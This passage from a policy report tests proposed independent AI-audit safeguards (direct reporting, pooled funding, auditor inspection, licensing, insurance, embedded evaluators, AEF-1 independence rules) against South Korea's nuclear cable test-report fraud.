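Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as the same failure. If the failure is a tester and its client secretly changing a failed result into a pass, Korea gives only weak grounds for expecting it in AI. It could happen, because some evaluators depend on developers and few outsiders can compare their reports with the original data. But AI auditing has no equivalent of Korea's state monopoly, the evaluators have public reputations, and a developer that can change its own passing threshold has less reason to risk falsifying a result.

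The conclusion is much stronger if the failure is that customers and officials trust a reassuring report while the maker holds evidence that would change their minds. This can happen without a conspiracy if the maker controls what the assessor sees or what the public reads, as Areva did for years and as many AI developers still can. The closest precedent is then the audit of Creusot Forge. The auditors admitted in a report not meant for the public that they could not judge the years before 2010.

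## Proposed safeguards, tested against the Korean case

The cable fraud took several steps, from JS Cable's choice of a tester to KHNP's acceptance of the false report. Researchers, legislators and AI evaluators have proposed many safeguards for AI audits. The table shows which steps of the fraud each safeguard would have blocked.

| Safeguard | Step it would have blocked | How the fraud could still have worked | Main cost |
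|---|---|---|---|
| Results sent directly to the user | Saehan TEP's rewriting, if RCM also reported directly | KHNP itself wanted a pass | Expert readers; more copies that could leak |
| A test plan on record before testing | The extra samples and the missing results | Nobody compared the report with the plan | Less freedom to adapt a test |
| Assigned testers, paid from a pool | JS Cable's choice of Saehan TEP | KHNP or KEPCO E&C put pressure on the assigned tester | A slower start; few testers to assign |
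| A body that inspects testers | The false report, perhaps years later | Inspectors read only Saehan TEP's file | A new body that industry could capture |
| Licences for testers | Saehan TEP's acceptance of a test it could not run | Saehan TEP subcontracted the test | Fewer testers |
| Compulsory insurance | KHNP's acceptance of the report without the original data | The insurer expected no accident | Premiums; insurers need the same scarce experts |
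| Government evaluators on site | KEPCO E&C's approval | The evaluators never saw RCM's report | Leaks; political pressure |
| A promise to hire an outside auditor | None | JS Cable did hire an outside tester | More work for the same few evaluators |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators | KEPCO E&C's review for a sister company | Saehan TEP answered the questions truthfully | Fewer eligible people |

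### Sending the results straight to the reader

After the scandal, KHNP required laboratories to send it their results directly instead of through the supplier. A supplier that never handles a report can't alter it or attach an old one to new goods. Reused reports and forged results made up 171 of the 247 false test reports for working reactors, so direct delivery would have stopped 69% of the false reports if suppliers were responsible for all 171. It would also have stopped the suppliers' forged certificates of 2012.

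The cable is a harder case because JS Cable had hired the laboratory, Saehan TEP. If the rule covered only the hired laboratory, Saehan TEP would have sent KHNP the same false report. The rule works only if subcontractors also send their own results, in which case KHNP would have received RCM's original report. Andrews-Speed writes that KHNP had asked for an acceptable result. If that is right, sending the original to KHNP would not have been enough, and the regulator would have needed a copy too.

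Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose something similar for AI. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the field's growth. They would send the full report to the developer and an oversight body. A business using the model would get the findings relevant to its use, without the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a formal statement of the scope, the result and its limits.

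They also want the evaluator to record a plan before testing starts, listing the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed, and to explain any later change. In the cable case, if the plan had specified six irradiated samples, the evaluator would have had to record JS Cable's second batch as a change, and a report with only three results would have looked incomplete. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a company could not avoid a bad result by withholding records.

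But someone has to read all this, and the Korean industry was already short of staff to verify documents. In AI, every extra copy of a report on how to get round a safeguard could help an attacker. Developers may share less with evaluators if they expect more people to read the findings.

### Assigning testers and pooling the money

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. By law, AI companies would pay fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting their test plans. An allocation committee would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough, and could rotate the work among qualified evaluators. A company could still object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

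This way of paying has precedents. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and the agency still decides whether to approve them. Voluntary funding is weaker, because the recipient can remain dependent on the company. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

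The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies would opt in to the fee that pays for the audits, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that competitors who pool money may run into antitrust law, and suggests that an independent non-profit run the fund. Kalkar and colleagues write that the administrator they have in mind does not exist yet.

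Assigning the testing laboratory would have stopped JS Cable from hiring Saehan TEP, and an assigned laboratory with its own steam chamber would not have needed RCM. But KHNP or KEPCO E&C could still have pressed the assigned laboratory to change its report. There would also have been few laboratories to choose from, since even in 2020 only two Korean bodies were accredited for the steam test.

Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This would have been the most useful part in Korea, because the cable failed when someone finally retested it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, recommends repeating mainly the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It also explains that repeating tests is difficult with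 AI because the second tester needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and because a model can give different answers to the same question.

The Gujarat auditors, who reported more honestly when they were assigned to clients and paid centrally, also earned a bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no extra pay for finding more faults. This is sensible while AI has so few measurements exact enough to base a bonus on.

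### A body that inspects auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could punish a poor auditor by withdrawing its accreditation. Until this body exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, which would not need a new law.

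Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body could work. It would re-examine some audits at random, some because the stakes were high, and some after credible complaints. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new work until the body had reviewed its status. The body would not evaluate AI models itself, because it would then be judging its competitors.

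South Korea had no such body when the cable forgery happened. Suppose an inspector had read a random tenth of Saehan TEP's reports every year, with old reports remaining in the pool. The chance of picking the cable report within five years, roughly the time the fraud lasted, would have been 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the inspector had read a tenth of only each year's new reports, the chance would have been 10%. Selecting some reports for their importance would have improved the odds, because the cable report concerned safety cables for several reactors.

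But picking the report would have exposed the fraud only if the inspector had also asked RCM for the original. An inspector who read only Saehan TEP's file might have found it complete and well organised.

Kalkar and colleagues also borrow an idea from forensic science: slipping test cases into an evaluator's ordinary work without saying which they are. In Korea, an inspector could have sent a laboratory a cable already known to fail. For AI, the test case could be a model with a planted fault. This would catch an evaluator that is incompetent or skips the work. It might miss one that falsifies results only when an important client asks, unless the inspector also pretended to be that client.

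A new inspection body would hire from the same small pool as the evaluators, leaving fewer people to do evaluations, and its inspectors might later want jobs at the firms they inspect. Its funding could also be a weakness if companies were free to stop paying when they were unhappy with it. The PCAOB avoids this by collecting compulsory fees under a budget that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves.

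### Licensed private verifiers

Under the model that has gone furthest in law, the government sets safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Legislators call these independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The non-profit Fathom promotes the idea, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market that AI companies would join voluntarily in return for a trusted signal and more legal clarity. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster.

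| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September | The state can designate verifiers; no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September | AI auditors have to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in May | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Large frontier developers need an outside audit every year from 2028 |
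| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April | A state commission studies the idea |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; not law | Licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers every six months |

Most of these details come from Kalkar and colleagues. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. CIO Dive reports that the state's registry will come with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois has the strictest of the state laws because it makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to be financially independent of the frontier companies.

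Kalkar and colleagues want each licence to cover only certain kinds of work. Under that rule, Saehan TEP should not have qualified for the accident test, because it had no steam chamber. But they would also let verifiers use specialist subcontractors, with one lead organisation accountable for the result. Saehan TEP and RCM had that arrangement, so licensing would have to be combined with direct reporting by subcontractors.

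A licence shows that an organisation can do the work, but the people who falsified the cable report didn't lack ability, and KEPCO E&C knew what the test required.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, says that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers under most of these schemes. The essay wrongly says that SB 813 failed, but its objection to letting developers choose verifiers still applies to the other schemes. When developers choose, competition among licensed verifiers could reward the lenient ones, as it did among New York's car inspection stations.

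This problem is more serious when a favourable finding brings legal benefits. In Connecticut, a company can use such a finding as evidence in a civil case. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. If South Korea had had a rule like Connecticut's, JS Cable could have used its false certificate in its own defence until someone exposed the fraud.

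### Insurers with their own money at stake

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. A verifier paid through fees may lose nothing when a model it approved causes harm.

Insurance could encourage audits even without a law. Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, said insurers could refuse to cover businesses that rely on AI unless someone had audited the models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). They could demand the same of AI developers that want cover. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, because an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to measure it. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe any of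 the American laws and bills they list as requiring insurance.

How much an insurer spends on checking depends on how much it expects to lose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an insurer had covered $100 million of damage from a faulty cable, and that the chance of an accident that revealed the fault was one in 10,000 a year. The expected loss would be

$100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $10,000 a year

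An insurer would not pay for many steam tests to avoid that. JS Cable's contract also capped what KHNP could recover from its suppliers, which would have reduced the insurer's interest further.

A policy that covered KHNP against shutdowns would have worked better. The shutdowns were so expensive that an insurer would have had good reason to ask for RCM's original report before KHNP installed the cable. But once the insurer had sold the policy and the cable was in place, it would have had the same reason as KHNP not to investigate closely.

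Insurance therefore suits AI harms that are fairly common and show up soon. If an AI agent had a one-in-twenty chance each year of breaking into a customer's system and causing $10 million of damage, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year, enough to justify paying for a serious test. Insurance is much less suited to catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital and has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that.

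Insurers would also need evaluators to tell them what to charge, and the two groups already overlap. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, according to the signatory list in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites American laws that already provide for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of private embedded evaluators is borrowed from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Resident inspectors, however, work for the regulator and don't need the company's invitation.

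In the cable case, a government evaluator stationed at KEPCO E&C might have seen RCM's report beside the altered one, while an evaluator at a reactor would have seen only the finished file. RCM's laboratory was in Canada, outside the Korean regulator's reach, so the evaluator's power to demand documents from KEPCO E&C would have mattered more than being stationed there. The NSSC already had power over reactor licences, but it still relied on KHNP's papers until it received the tip.

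An evaluator on site can find things that outside testers miss, but being on site doesn't guarantee access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues.

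Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators, whether or not they come from the government, will see more secrets, sometimes by accident, and will take up the company's staff time. To prevent leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and imposing cooling-off periods by contract. But supervision could undermine the purpose of the visit, because few employees would report a problem to an evaluator with a company supervisor listening.

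Government evaluators could also face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts. Kalkar and colleagues add that limits on government pay and sudden funding cuts are reasons to consider an oversight body outside the government. But a private body can't order a company to stop, which is what the NSSC did once it had proof.

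Another dispute is over what the government may do with a finding. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and be able to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A similar rule in South Korea might have kept the reactors with the bad cable running, because the cable was dangerous only in an accident and nobody could say that an accident was imminent.

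### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In an accord signed with the White House on 29 September 2026, AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response to them.

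The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

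A company without an auditor therefore had four weeks to find one. That is enough time to sign a contract, but probably not to compare several evaluators or negotiate good terms for access and publication.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring the firm business and keep out some competitors.

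The cable case supports the objection anyway. JS Cable hired an outside tester, so it would have met a promise to "hire an external auditor". Desai also says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses. KEPCO E&C was in a similar position, because it designed the plants for its sister company and then reviewed the cable report.

Kalkar and colleagues share the worry that voluntary promises will undermine independent verification, although they too would benefit from stricter rules. The accord may still do some good if the auditors can report directly to the board committee. A director who reads an auditor's own report is harder to mislead than one who gets a summary from the managers responsible.

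### How evaluators define independence

AI evaluators had tried to define independence before the accord. On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. They set five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
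- Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the board, and companies should redact only for a few stated reasons and within a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding should continue after such findings.
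- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The condition on business ties would be hard to meet in practice. Apollo Research, for example, would break it if a developer it assessed became a major customer for its monitoring tool. The condition on disagreement fits the Korean case best. If RCM had been free to publish its results and had routinely done so, Saehan TEP could not have altered them without risking a public contradiction.

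The signatories point to a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of rules that others could adopt. The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance*, published it on 4 December 2025. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Transluce and METR have both since used AEF-1 in their own work. Evaluators know the practical problems best, but they also had an interest in rules that they could already meet.

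In an essay on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the main committee of medical journal editors is about one page. AEF-1's employment question still leaves out past jobs and pending offers.

Saehan TEP could have truthfully answered "No" to that question. Its vice president had already left KEPCO E&C, which neither made the cable nor competed with its maker. Another question in the standard is whether the company under evaluation controls the evaluator, and JS Cable did not control Saehan TEP. Saehan TEP could have filled in this part of the form honestly and then falsified the report.

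Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its competitor, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the developer held. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To show how these gaps can combine, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded the company under test with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father invests in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers a job at four times the salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of these conflicts.

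AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and an honest evaluator would apply that general rule to all of these. METR, for example, disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. But a general rule depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, which people are bad at. Adding questions about past jobs and pending offers would take almost no effort.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. A bar as long as South Korea's three years would exclude some of the people who know most about how developers train their models, at a time when evaluators are already short of staff. Requiring disclosure from everyone, but barring people only from assessing a recent or likely future employer, would keep most of them available.

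Some people involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing to AEF-1, which led to the second essay. The Forum does not appear to have published a reply to the second.

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest for the Forum to answer, because no disclosure form can remove an evaluator's worry about not being invited back. The letter's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and funding but does not guarantee another invitation. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the fund's administrator assign the next evaluation and that an arbitrator make binding decisions about what the company must show the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would guarantee verifiers as a group regular work from the largest developers, but developers would typically choose the verifier, so one who had written a harsh report could still lose the next contract six months later.
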